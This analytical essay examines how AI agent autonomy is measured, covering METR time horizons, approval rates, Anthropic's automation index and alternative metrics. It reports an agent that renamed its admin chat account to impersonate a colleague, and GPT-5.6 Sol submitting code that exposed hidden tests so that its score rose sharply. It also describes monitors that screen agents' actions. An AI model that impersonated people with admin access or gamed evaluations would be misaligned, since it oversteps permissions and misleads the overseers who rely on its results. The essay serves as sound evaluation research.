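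Autonomy doesn't affect these performance ratings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI against a set of criteria, notes that the framework grades autonomy separately, as a dimension of how people and systems interact. A system rated Expert therefore keeps that rating even if it acts only when someone asks it to. A time horizon would belong with the performance ratings, although hours don't convert into percentiles of human skill.

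### Four hard cases

Task length, run time, intervention interval and permissions can vary almost independently of one another. The first three rows of the table use invented but plausible numbers, and the last row is a thought experiment from METR.

| Case | Task length | Run time | Intervention interval | Permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent with a one-week horizon that needs frequent approval | 40 hours | 5 hours | 10 minutes | Must stop for approval every 10 minutes |
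| A simple backup script | 10 minutes, repeated every night | About a minute a night for three years | Three years | May copy one folder to one disk |
| A fast coding agent | 8 hours | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | May change anything in one project until it reports back |
| An AI with a three-year horizon | About 6,000 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Unspecified |

The agent that needs approval is week-level by task length but can't work alone for 15 minutes. It stops for approval 29 times in five hours of work. Users are often too busy to answer at once, so these stops can cause long delays. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that agents at the company spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. At that rate, the five hours of work would take about 25 hours to finish.

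The 10-minute interval also doesn't measure how much the human contributes. A user who saves the project by correcting the plan twice contributes more than one who clicks "approve" 29 times without reading. Feng and colleagues warn about such rubber-stamping. They also point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

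A backup script that runs every night for three years works unsupervised for longer than almost any AI agent, though it isn't an agent itself. Doing the backups by hand would take a person ten minutes a night, or about 180 hours in total. Under METR's rule, this is a ten-minute task done about 1,100 times, not a single task that takes more than a month of human work. The script can safely run alone because it does one predictable thing and has access to very little. A system can therefore work unsupervised for a long time without a long time horizon if its work consists of short, separate tasks.

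**The fast agent.** According to METR, agents tend to be faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. This agent is 24 times faster than a person, which makes its intervention interval misleading. If a company requires a person to check every agent at least once an hour, this agent could finish three tasks between checks that would each take a person eight hours, leaving the reviewer with three days of human work to check.

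Faster text generation makes uninterrupted running time an even worse measure of autonomy. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut the agent's run time from 20 minutes to 8 if it spends all its time generating text. By that measure, the agent would have become less autonomous, although nobody had reduced its permissions.

Thomas Kwa concluded in METR's note on the limits of the task-length measure that nobody can say whether an AI that can do three-year tasks would need the usual feedback from a manager, because METR's tasks didn't include any such feedback.

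The task length itself is also uncertain. Most work that takes people months involves collaboration, so the three years probably include a manager's help. Without that help, the same person might need five years, or might spend three years building the wrong thing. Before timing people, a tester would have to decide how much feedback they get, and then give the AI the same amount. This would be impractical with three-year projects, but testers could compare results with and without a manager on tasks that take a few days.

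### How much independence people give agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study looked at what users allowed agents to do. It used two sources because each had limits. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, but nearly all of them involved programming. It also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that thousands of customers had built on its models. These actions covered more kinds of work but couldn't be linked into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading it.

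The median turn in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The increase was smooth even when new models came out. Anthropic reasons that if ability alone determined the length of turns, they would have jumped with each release. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

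The gap between these turns and METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is not evidence of an overhang. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes, almost exactly the 42 minutes Anthropic reports for the 99.9th percentile. The smooth increase is better evidence, but users may also have started giving Claude larger tasks. And because a turn ends when the agent finishes, many short turns probably come from small requests rather than distrust.

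The use of automatic approval is a more direct measure of permission than task length. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

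Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every step. Interrupting gives users who have switched approvals off a way to stop mistakes, which users who approve each action have little reason to use. A longer interval between interventions can therefore mean that people supervise the agent differently, even if they are just as attentive.

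The agent also affects how independently it works. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Asking more questions on hard tasks is sensible, but it could give a very capable agent a shorter intervention interval than a careless one.

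Among the separately sampled actions, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of actions in complex work, compared with 87% in the simplest work. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer reviewed an agent's work later.

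The figures also don't show what share of agents work alone, because agents that take many actions count more heavily in the sample. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people may give agents more freedom than they would in legal or medical work because they can test code before using it.

### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses automation levels, or ALs, from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI thinks time horizons miss much of this work, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

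| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's research work, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0–AL2 | Nothing, or helps with parts of a task while a human does most of it | Under 10% |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, leads | Does most of a task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
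| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports 26% at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, and the AL3 share follows from these two figures. The AL4 share was below 1% in February.

Narayanan found it unclear what level 5 would look like. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as an AI that would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Most of METR's agents start from a task that somebody else has defined, so even a very long horizon on those tasks wouldn't show that an agent can identify a problem or decide what work it requires.

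To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the 26% figure is too high.

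The index also mixes ability with permission. A task may stay at AL4 because Claude still makes mistakes that a person has to correct, or because Anthropic requires a person to approve work that is already good enough. The two situations call for opposite decisions about giving Claude more freedom, but they get the same rating. The levels don't account for task length either, so a ten-minute job and a two-week project can both be AL4.

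METR gave an outside assessment in November 2026, after working with Anthropic from August to October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded researchers mainly use the models as assistants, and that progress doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. This fits an index with nothing at AL5. But readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

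In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the bottleneck by the time Claude's share was 80%. An AI can therefore write nearly all of a project's code while people still decide what to build and whether to accept it.

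Some of the checking is automatic. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that a monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more review, and about 50 of these reached a human. Neither "supervised" nor "unsupervised" fully describes these agents, because they could go a long time without human intervention while software checked everything they did.

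### Long runs with few consequential actions

None of these measures of length shows what an agent can damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of finding Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited for a reply.

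The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes and spent the last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. Only two actions, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person, made changes that mattered outside the agent. Counting actions or minutes would make this look like substantial independent work.

The run was long because the agent was stuck. Wang, Wen and colleagues observe more generally that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A company that ranked its agents by how long they ran without help could reward the ones that failed to detect that they were making no progress.

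Checking this agent every ten minutes might have stopped the pointless waiting, but it would probably have come too late to prevent the renaming. Requiring approval for changes to user accounts would have prevented it with a single question. Rules based on what an action can change protect better here than rules based on time, but they are harder to write because someone has to predict which actions will matter. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for agents that decide when to ask for approval.

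Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions in its sample as irreversible, giving emails to customers as an example. That is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of a million, and the percentage doesn't measure how serious each one was. An agent could make thousands of harmless changes to a draft and then send one message that loses a customer.

### Too little freedom and too much

Anthropic's internal data are some evidence that people were restricting agents more than necessary. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the model and the tasks may both have changed during those months, so the data don't show that fewer interventions caused the improvement, or that eliminating them would be wise.

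Companies can also have good reasons to give an agent less autonomy than it could handle. Feng and colleagues mention work where mistakes are expensive, where someone must be accountable, or where people want to learn by doing part of it themselves. A law firm might let an agent draft a contract but require a lawyer to approve each clause, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. The client may be paying for the lawyer's responsibility as much as for the text, so the agent's unused ability isn't necessarily wasted.

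There is also evidence that users give agents too much freedom. Experienced users turn on full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, which is a lot for agents that often fail at longer tasks, although these users may choose safe tasks or check the results afterwards. It is more worrying that people are less involved in complex work, where mistakes are probably harder to find. Anthropic explains that people can't easily approve every step when there are hundreds, but that doesn't make the agents more reliable.

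Agents don't always catch their own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. But it does show that giving an agent more time to work alone won't necessarily help once it has gone wrong.

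Developers restricted some long-horizon agents in 2026 after incidents. In one case, OpenAI paused some training, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### What a long horizon makes possible

An agent that fails nearly every eight-hour task can't usefully work on one alone, however much freedom it has. A sufficiently long time horizon is therefore close to a requirement for doing a long task without help, if the task can't be split up. But people still have to allow the agent to work unsupervised, and they need reasons beyond its time horizon to think that is a good idea.

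An agent with a 40-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would complete about 72% of eight-hour tasks if its success fell with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's did. One company might let the agent work overnight on a copy of the company's code and have an engineer review the result each morning. Another might let it change a live customer database overnight. The agent would fail on more than a quarter of nights at both companies, but the first would lose some computing time and part of a morning, while the second might lose customer records. The horizon is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which company should let the agent work alone.

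A defender of the premise could reply that permission tends to follow ability. People have more to gain from leaving agents alone as the agents improve, and horizons did grow during the months when Claude's AL4 share rose from under 1% to 26%. A growing horizon is therefore a reasonable sign that people will soon supervise agents less. But permission can also change while ability stays the same, since the longest turns in Claude Code grew between model releases too. Determining how independently an agent works today requires looking at its settings and usage records.

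## Where to draw the lines: a work-day, a work-week or a work-month

Classifying agents as day-level, week-level or month-level assumes that something changes when an agent crosses from one level to the next. People usually define the levels in working hours, with 8 to a day, 40 to a week and about 167 to a month, so a day-level agent has a 50% horizon of at least 8 hours but less than 40.

METR counts a work-month as 167 hours, while Lee counts it as four 40-hour weeks, or 160 hours. This difference of about 4% is tiny, because the best agents' horizons grow that much in about a week at the current pace. Whether the month is measured in working hours at all matters far more.

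### Working hours, clock hours and run time

A calendar day has 24 hours, a calendar week 168 and an average month about 730. The table ranks three horizons using these hours instead of working hours. The last column gives the time an agent would take if it worked five times as fast as a person. That speed is illustrative, since METR describes agents as typically "several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete.

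| 50% horizon | Level in working hours | Level in clock hours | Run time at five times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | Day | Below day | 2.4 hours |
| 40 hours | Week | Day | 8 hours |
| 168 hours | Month | Week | 34 hours |

A calendar week, at 168 hours, is almost exactly as long as METR's working month. Two people who agree that an agent has a 168-hour horizon could therefore disagree about whether it is week-level or month-level.

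The result also depends on how long the agent runs. In Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's five stages, an agent can spend "several days" working on a user's behalf. The agent with the 40-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour task in one working day, so that task wouldn't show that it meets this description. An agent that worked at the same speed for three days and nights would complete 360 hours of human work, or more than two working months.

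### The case for and against calendar units

People already assign and review work by the day and the week, so a manager can picture "week-level" more easily than "level 4".

The units are also convenient because the ratios between them are similar. A working week is five working days, and a working month is about four weeks. An agent whose horizon grew at a steady exponential rate would therefore spend about as long at the day level as at the week level, although equal ratios of time aren't necessarily equal steps in ability.

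An agent's success rate doesn't change abruptly at 8 or 40 hours. If success fell with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, agents with horizons of 7.5 and 8.5 hours would complete about 49% and 51% of eight-hour tasks, yet only the second would be day-level. Two day-level agents could differ much more. One with an 8-hour horizon would complete half of the eight-hour tasks, while one with a 39-hour horizon would complete 72%.

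A line across a smooth curve can be useful even though nothing changes abruptly there, as when exam boards turn continuous marks into grades. But a label that implies a new kind of usefulness or danger needs a better justification than convenience.

Defenders of the scale can point to the time managers save when an agent takes longer tasks. Leaving failures aside, 40 hours of work requires five briefings if the agent takes a day's work at a time and only one if it takes a week's. But this benefit also grows gradually. An agent that could take 20 hours of work at a time would need two briefings, so it would have most of the advantage of a week-level agent while still being day-level.

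Human reporting schedules may not suit AI agents. Employees often report at the end of the day because that is when they stop working. An agent five times as fast as a person finishes a day's work in about an hour and a half, and by the end of an eight-hour shift it may have produced a week's worth. How often someone should check it depends on how quickly it works and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do, and neither changes when the agent's time horizon passes eight hours.

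### Boundaries where the work itself changes

A scale could instead place its boundaries where tasks start to require something new, such as working with other people. METR notes that most work that takes people months involves collaboration. If people could do most tasks below a certain length alone but needed colleagues for most longer ones, that length would be a meaningful boundary.

METR's data can't show how long someone can work on a task before needing to talk to someone else, because the tasks involve no colleagues. A company could look for this point in its own records by noting how long each assignment took and whether the employee had to consult anyone. The answer would probably vary by job, since a salesperson may need to speak to a customer within minutes and a novelist may work alone for a year.

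The need for lasting memory is a less promising boundary. Debugging a complex system can require such memory within hours, well before a task takes a month. A harness can help by keeping notes once the record of the work is too long for the model to read all at once. That point depends on the model and on how much text the task produces, so two agents may reach it at different numbers of human hours.

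Choosing goals is closer to what people usually mean by autonomy, but it isn't strongly tied to task length either. Someone writing a compiler may work for months toward a goal that never changes, while a support engineer can choose a goal in five minutes by deciding which of ten complaints to deal with first.

Ngo's examples of one-month tasks include founding a startup and supervising a large project, which involve other people and changing goals. A month-long (167-hour) programming task may involve neither, so an agent could complete one without showing that it could do the work Ngo had in mind.

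A scale could require these abilities directly, for example by reserving its top level for agents that have completed projects with colleagues. But it would then rank agents by the kind of work they can do, and task length would matter less. If a scale is based only on task length, 8, 40 and 167 hours are reasonable conventions, but there is no evidence that agents change in kind at those points.

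### How far apart the boundaries are

According to Faisal, the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues imply that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The table compares that rate with the seven-month doubling time that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for the period since 2019.

| Step | Ratio | Doublings | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
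| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to 40 hours | 5 | 2.3 | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| 40 to 167 hours | 4.2 | 2.1 | 7.4 months | 14 months |
| 8 to 167 hours | 20.9 | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |

In April 2026 Lee calculated that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, AI would complete week-long tasks some time in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. Reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week came sooner, in November 2026. If its horizon is 40 hours and the faster rate continues, the best agents will reach 167 hours, a working month, around the middle of 2027. They would reach the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo requires for an Automated Coder about 13 months later. METR cautions that reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends at these lengths, because it hasn't precisely defined the range of tasks its suite represents.

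Each level is only slightly wider than METR's margin of error, which has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With that margin, an estimate of 20 hours means a horizon between 10 and 40 hours, a range two doublings wide. An estimate's range fits inside the day level only if the estimate is between 16 and 20 hours, and inside the week level only if it is between 80 and 83.5 hours.

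If the best agents' horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow from 16 to 20 hours in about five weeks, and from 80 to 83.5 hours in about one week. The agents would spend seven or eight months at each level, and for most of that time the margin of error would extend beyond that level. METR estimates that using different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, which is enough to move it from 16 to 20 hours.

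### The error range for Claude Opus 4.6

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is even less certain. METR puts it at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which extends from below the day boundary to above the week boundary. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the November rate.

Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. An estimate of 8 hours would have put the model exactly on the work-day boundary.

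Day-level is still the best guess. If the errors on each side of 12 hours follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 18% chance that the true horizon is below 8 hours, a 74% chance that it is at the day level, and an 8% chance that it is above 40 hours. This rough calculation treats METR's confidence interval as a statement of probability and ignores errors in the human times, which the interval doesn't cover.

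### Rules for awarding a level

Anyone who runs an autonomy scale needs a rule for handling such uncertain estimates. The table applies four rules to Opus 4.6 and to Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR could only estimate as at least 16 hours.

| Rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point estimate reaches the boundary | Day-level | At least day-level |
| Lower end of the 95% interval reaches the boundary | Below day-level | Depends on the width of its interval |
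| Direct test with tasks of that length | Too few tasks to decide | Day-level in cybersecurity |
| Provisional award for six months | Day-level until August 2026 | At least day-level until November 2026 |

Assigning levels by point estimate is simple and suits forecasting, where errors on individual models matter less than the trend. Opus 4.6 would have been day-level at both METR's first estimate of 14.5 hours and its corrected estimate of 12. But near a boundary, a small change in the estimate can change the level. Naam reports Todd's estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. An increase from 39 to 40 hours would move them from day-level to week-level.

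A company that wants to rely on an agent could require the lower end of the agent's confidence interval, not just the central estimate, to reach the threshold. Opus 4.6 would then miss the 8-hour day level because its interval starts at 5 hours. METR's "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview reflects the limit of what its task suite could measure, so it can't simply be treated as the lower end of a confidence interval. A 16-hour estimate would have a lower end of 8 hours, exactly on the boundary, if the margin were a factor of two, and under 7 hours if the margin were as large as Opus 4.6's.

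With a margin of a factor of two, this rule delays each award by one doubling, or 3.6 months at the November rate. A buyer may accept that delay, but a safety policy should use the upper end instead. If a developer must add protections before an agent becomes week-level, waiting for the lower end to reach 40 hours could mean acting too late. Opus 4.6, with an upper end of 66 hours, would already count as week-level under such a policy.

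A tester could assess the day level directly, without fitting a curve, by collecting tasks that take people about eight hours and awarding the level to any agent that completes more than half. OpenAI reports its workplace results in a similar form. Its agents, working alone, would fail a 50% test on both two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, however long their time horizons are on METR's suite.

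Such a test of Opus 4.6 would need many more tasks than METR had. The model's fitted curve predicts success on about 56% of eight-hour tasks, and a tester would need roughly 250 independent tasks to distinguish that from 50% with 95% confidence. Version 1.1 of METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them.

Fewer tasks are enough when the result is stronger. Mythos Preview passed every run on AISI's six cybersecurity tasks of eight hours or more. An agent with an even chance on each task would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. This is good evidence that the model is at least day-level in cybersecurity, although AISI had few human completion times for those tasks. METR's suite at the time could not have tested either model at 40 hours. One of the suite's hardest tasks, fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot, takes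 people about 30 hours.

A level could also be provisional and expire after, say, six months, because better tests may show that it was wrong even if the agent hasn't become less capable. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 lasted less than two weeks, so six months may be too long if nobody can revise the level sooner. A level awarded to Mythos Preview on 8 May would have expired on 8 November, 12 days before METR published results that included far longer tasks.

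If levels expired every six months, though, someone would have to repeat the tests, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model even once. In September 2026, it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. Many agents would lose their levels simply because nobody had time to retest them.

A direct test gives the most convincing evidence because it measures success at the task length named in the label. A well-funded tester could assemble enough eight-hour tasks, but assembling enough 167-hour tasks would be much harder.

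### Why month-long levels are hardest to test

Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. Thirty tasks of 167 hours, with four attempts at each, would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. At METR's rates, that would cost $1 million to $2 million before bonuses. If half the attempts failed, there would be only about two usable times per task.

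Recruitment might be harder than raising the money. Lee expects that METR would struggle to find experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs. Those available might also be unusually fast or slow.

Human attempts in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* were limited to eight hours. Testers can avoid month-long attempts by estimating the human time instead, as METR did in November, according to Newsroom America. But if an estimate is off by a factor of two, a task estimated at 167 hours could really take 84 or 334. A test meant for the month level might then consist largely of week-level tasks.

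Running the agents would be easier than having people attempt the tasks. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 167-hour task in about 33 hours, and METR could start all six runs at once. A person working normal hours would need a month for one attempt, and in that month the best agents' horizons would grow by about a fifth at the November rate.

Suitable month-long tasks are also scarce, since a month of separate small jobs wouldn't count. Writing a C compiler or a web browser would qualify, but the source code of several compilers and browsers is public, so a model may have seen much of the solution in training.

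A month-long task without colleagues would be unlike most of the work it is supposed to represent. A tester could hire people to play the colleagues, but that would cost more, and the people would behave differently in each run. An AI could play them more cheaply, but the agent's success would then depend partly on how helpful the other AI was.

Feedback from a manager causes a similar problem. A person doing a month-long task might meet a manager once a week. An agent that finishes the same task in 33 hours may never have a meeting if the tester keeps that schedule. If the tester instead allows a meeting after every 40 hours' worth of human work, the agent will need one every eight hours, including at night. The agent might succeed with the more frequent meetings and fail without them, and there is no agreed rule for which result should determine its level.

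The goal may also change during the month. An engineer might learn in the second week that customers don't need half of the planned features, and persuade the company to drop them. A scoring program written at the start would fail the engineer and pass an agent that built the unwanted features. Human reviewers could take the change into account, but as Lee points out, people struggle to judge even human workers in such cases.

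## What a level claim based on task length should state

People who want a better label than "day-level agent" can replace human hours with another unit, or keep the hours and state what hours don't measure. Researchers proposed several alternatives in 2026, and each fixes some problems with task length but adds others.

### Counting steps instead of hours

In March 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed measuring tasks by their number of steps. They group an agent's recorded actions, such as mouse clicks in a presentation program, into small steps with a clear goal, such as adjusting the title fonts or switching the colour theme. They then group those into larger steps, such as editing the layout and theme. A task's complexity is the number of these small steps it contains. If editing the layout and theme consists of just the two steps above, its complexity is 2.

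An agent's autonomy level is the highest complexity k at which its success rate SR(k) reaches a chosen threshold H:

Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Counting steps avoids some of the problems with measuring task length in human time. Slow contractors can't make a task look longer, and testers don't have to pay anyone to work on a task for a month.

However, steps vary in difficulty, just as hours of work do. Finding the cause of a rare crash and renaming a file could each be one step. A step count also largely leaves out how steps depend on one another and how the environment changes during the work. Wang and colleagues recognise both as further kinds of complexity.

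To check the measure, a language model compared tasks at neighbouring levels. It judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. But "more complex" meant only that a person planning the task would expect more steps, so the check doesn't show that agents find those tasks harder. The steps in the measure also come from agents' own runs, so two agents that approach a task differently could give it different complexities, whereas human time at least doesn't depend on the agent under test.

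In software engineering, one of the agents' best domains, their success still fell sharply as tasks became more complex, while they showed greater autonomy in design. On tasks that involved finding information or coordinating with others, agents struggled particularly with the simpler ones. The formula handles this badly because it assigns the highest level an agent passes, even if the agent fails lower ones. With an 80% threshold, an agent that completes 60% of two-step tasks and 85% of five-step tasks gets level 5. Wang and colleagues require statistical confidence in the success rate, which guards against lucky results but doesn't solve this problem when an agent really is worse at shorter tasks.

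The measure can help users divide up work. In one example, a user wants at least an 80% chance that an agent will correctly implement a reinforcement learning algorithm. The whole task is too complex to meet that threshold, so the system recommends giving the agent smaller parts, such as a single loop of the program. The level still describes the agent's ability, so an agent that can do six-step tasks alone keeps its level even if its user approves every step. To know how independently the agent works, a buyer would need something like Feng and colleagues' user roles.

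### Autonomy and horizon on separate axes

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomy from horizon. It defines autonomy as the share of decisions an agent takes without a person, and horizon as the length of the agent's own work in actions, tokens or clock time. METR's results measure the time a person would need for a task, but the paper cites them as evidence that the agent's horizon has grown from minutes to hours.

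They mark four limits on the horizon axis. A person who supervises closely can handle each one, but a more autonomous agent needs a harness to handle them.

| Limit | Example at work | What the harness has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context window, the text a model can read at once | A support ticket outlives the conversation that opened it | Keep notes in files outside the conversation |
| Process lifetime, how long a program runs before it stops | A job outlives the software environment it started in | Resume from a saved state |
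| Attention interval, the time between a person's check-ins | A decision waits for a manager | Continue under decisions the person has already made |
| Failure interval, the time until some component breaks | A system fails in the middle of a project | Detect the failure and recover |

Nijkamp and colleagues tested their own harness for ten days on one project, which was to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning. A person checked in once a day. The agent went through 211 cycles of waking, reading its notes, acting and saving its state, and it lost its context 47 times. It referred matters to the person 25 times and reproduced the result. Nijkamp and colleagues call this an existence proof rather than a benchmark because it was a single project.

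The ten days are run time, so nobody can place the project on METR's scale without an estimate of how long a researcher would have needed.

The share of decisions is also hard to measure. The 25 referrals equal about 12% of the 211 cycles, but one cycle can contain many decisions, and naming a file matters less than stopping an experiment. A level statement can instead list which decisions the agent must refer to a person and state how often that person is available.

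### Measuring in money

For work that aims to improve a score, METR (July 2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget but not above it, because agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then run out of ideas, while people continue to make progress.

METR designed the measure partly to fix two weaknesses of the time horizon. Pass-or-fail scoring discards information about how good a result is, and the time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend on computing or experiments.

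METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, participants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together gained 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined such interviews with a language model's estimates and estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

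Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300, for an improvement of about 1.5%. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest.

At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, which would put Opus 4.8 at the day level. METR considers this conversion awkward because experiments accounted for most of the agents' costs. The result also depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress.

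| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest assumed cost, GPT-5.5 has a longer expenditure horizon than Opus 4.8. The time horizon is much less sensitive, since it only halves if people need half as long for every task.

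The measure has other limits. It covers only agents working alone, although most researchers use them as assistants. It needs a clear score that improves fairly steadily, which excludes much research. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on this contest. Once agents stop falling behind people at large budgets, the curves no longer cross, so the expenditure horizon doesn't exist.

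The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study also left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In September, METR (2026) used a constrained version of the speedrun as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

Even a level stated in human hours could usefully include the price of the agent's work. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost. But the NanoGPT agents became less cost-effective than people after a few thousand dollars of spending, so a price measured on one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another.

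### A full statement for Claude Mythos Preview

Human hours remain the most widely used unit, and a careful tester can state the missing information alongside them. The table gives that information for Claude Mythos Preview. Most entries come from METR, but the interval comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a press report, and the 80% horizon comes from Naam.

| Part of the statement | Claude Mythos Preview |
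| --- | --- |
| Model | An early version |
| Harness | One that METR selected; its options include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex |
| Domain | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Task suite | Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, of which 5 take people 16 hours or more |
| Whose time | Skilled people who are new to the project |
| 50% horizon | At least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours |
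| 80% horizon | About 4 hours; for Claude Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed this figure by a factor of about two |
| Scoring rule | Automatic pass or fail, with human review of runs that may involve cheating |
| Human help during the test | None |
| Permissions in use | Each developer or customer sets these; the test doesn't cover them |
| Date | 8 May 2026, before METR added far longer tasks |

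The scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. METR's (2026) report on the model describes submissions that contained code for revealing a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. METR also believes that the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a level claim should state both the harness and the scoring rule.

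A buyer who sees only "day-level agent" could draw several conclusions that these figures don't support.

| What the buyer may conclude | What the figures support |
| --- | --- |
| It dependably finishes a day's work | It would fail about a third of eight-hour tasks |
| It can do a day of any kind of work | The tasks were mostly technical and had clear success tests |
| It can run for a day without supervision | It worked without help, but agents are typically several times faster than people |
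| It is safe to let it act without approval | The test provides no evidence about this |
| The product on sale performs this well | METR tested an early version in a harness of its own choosing |
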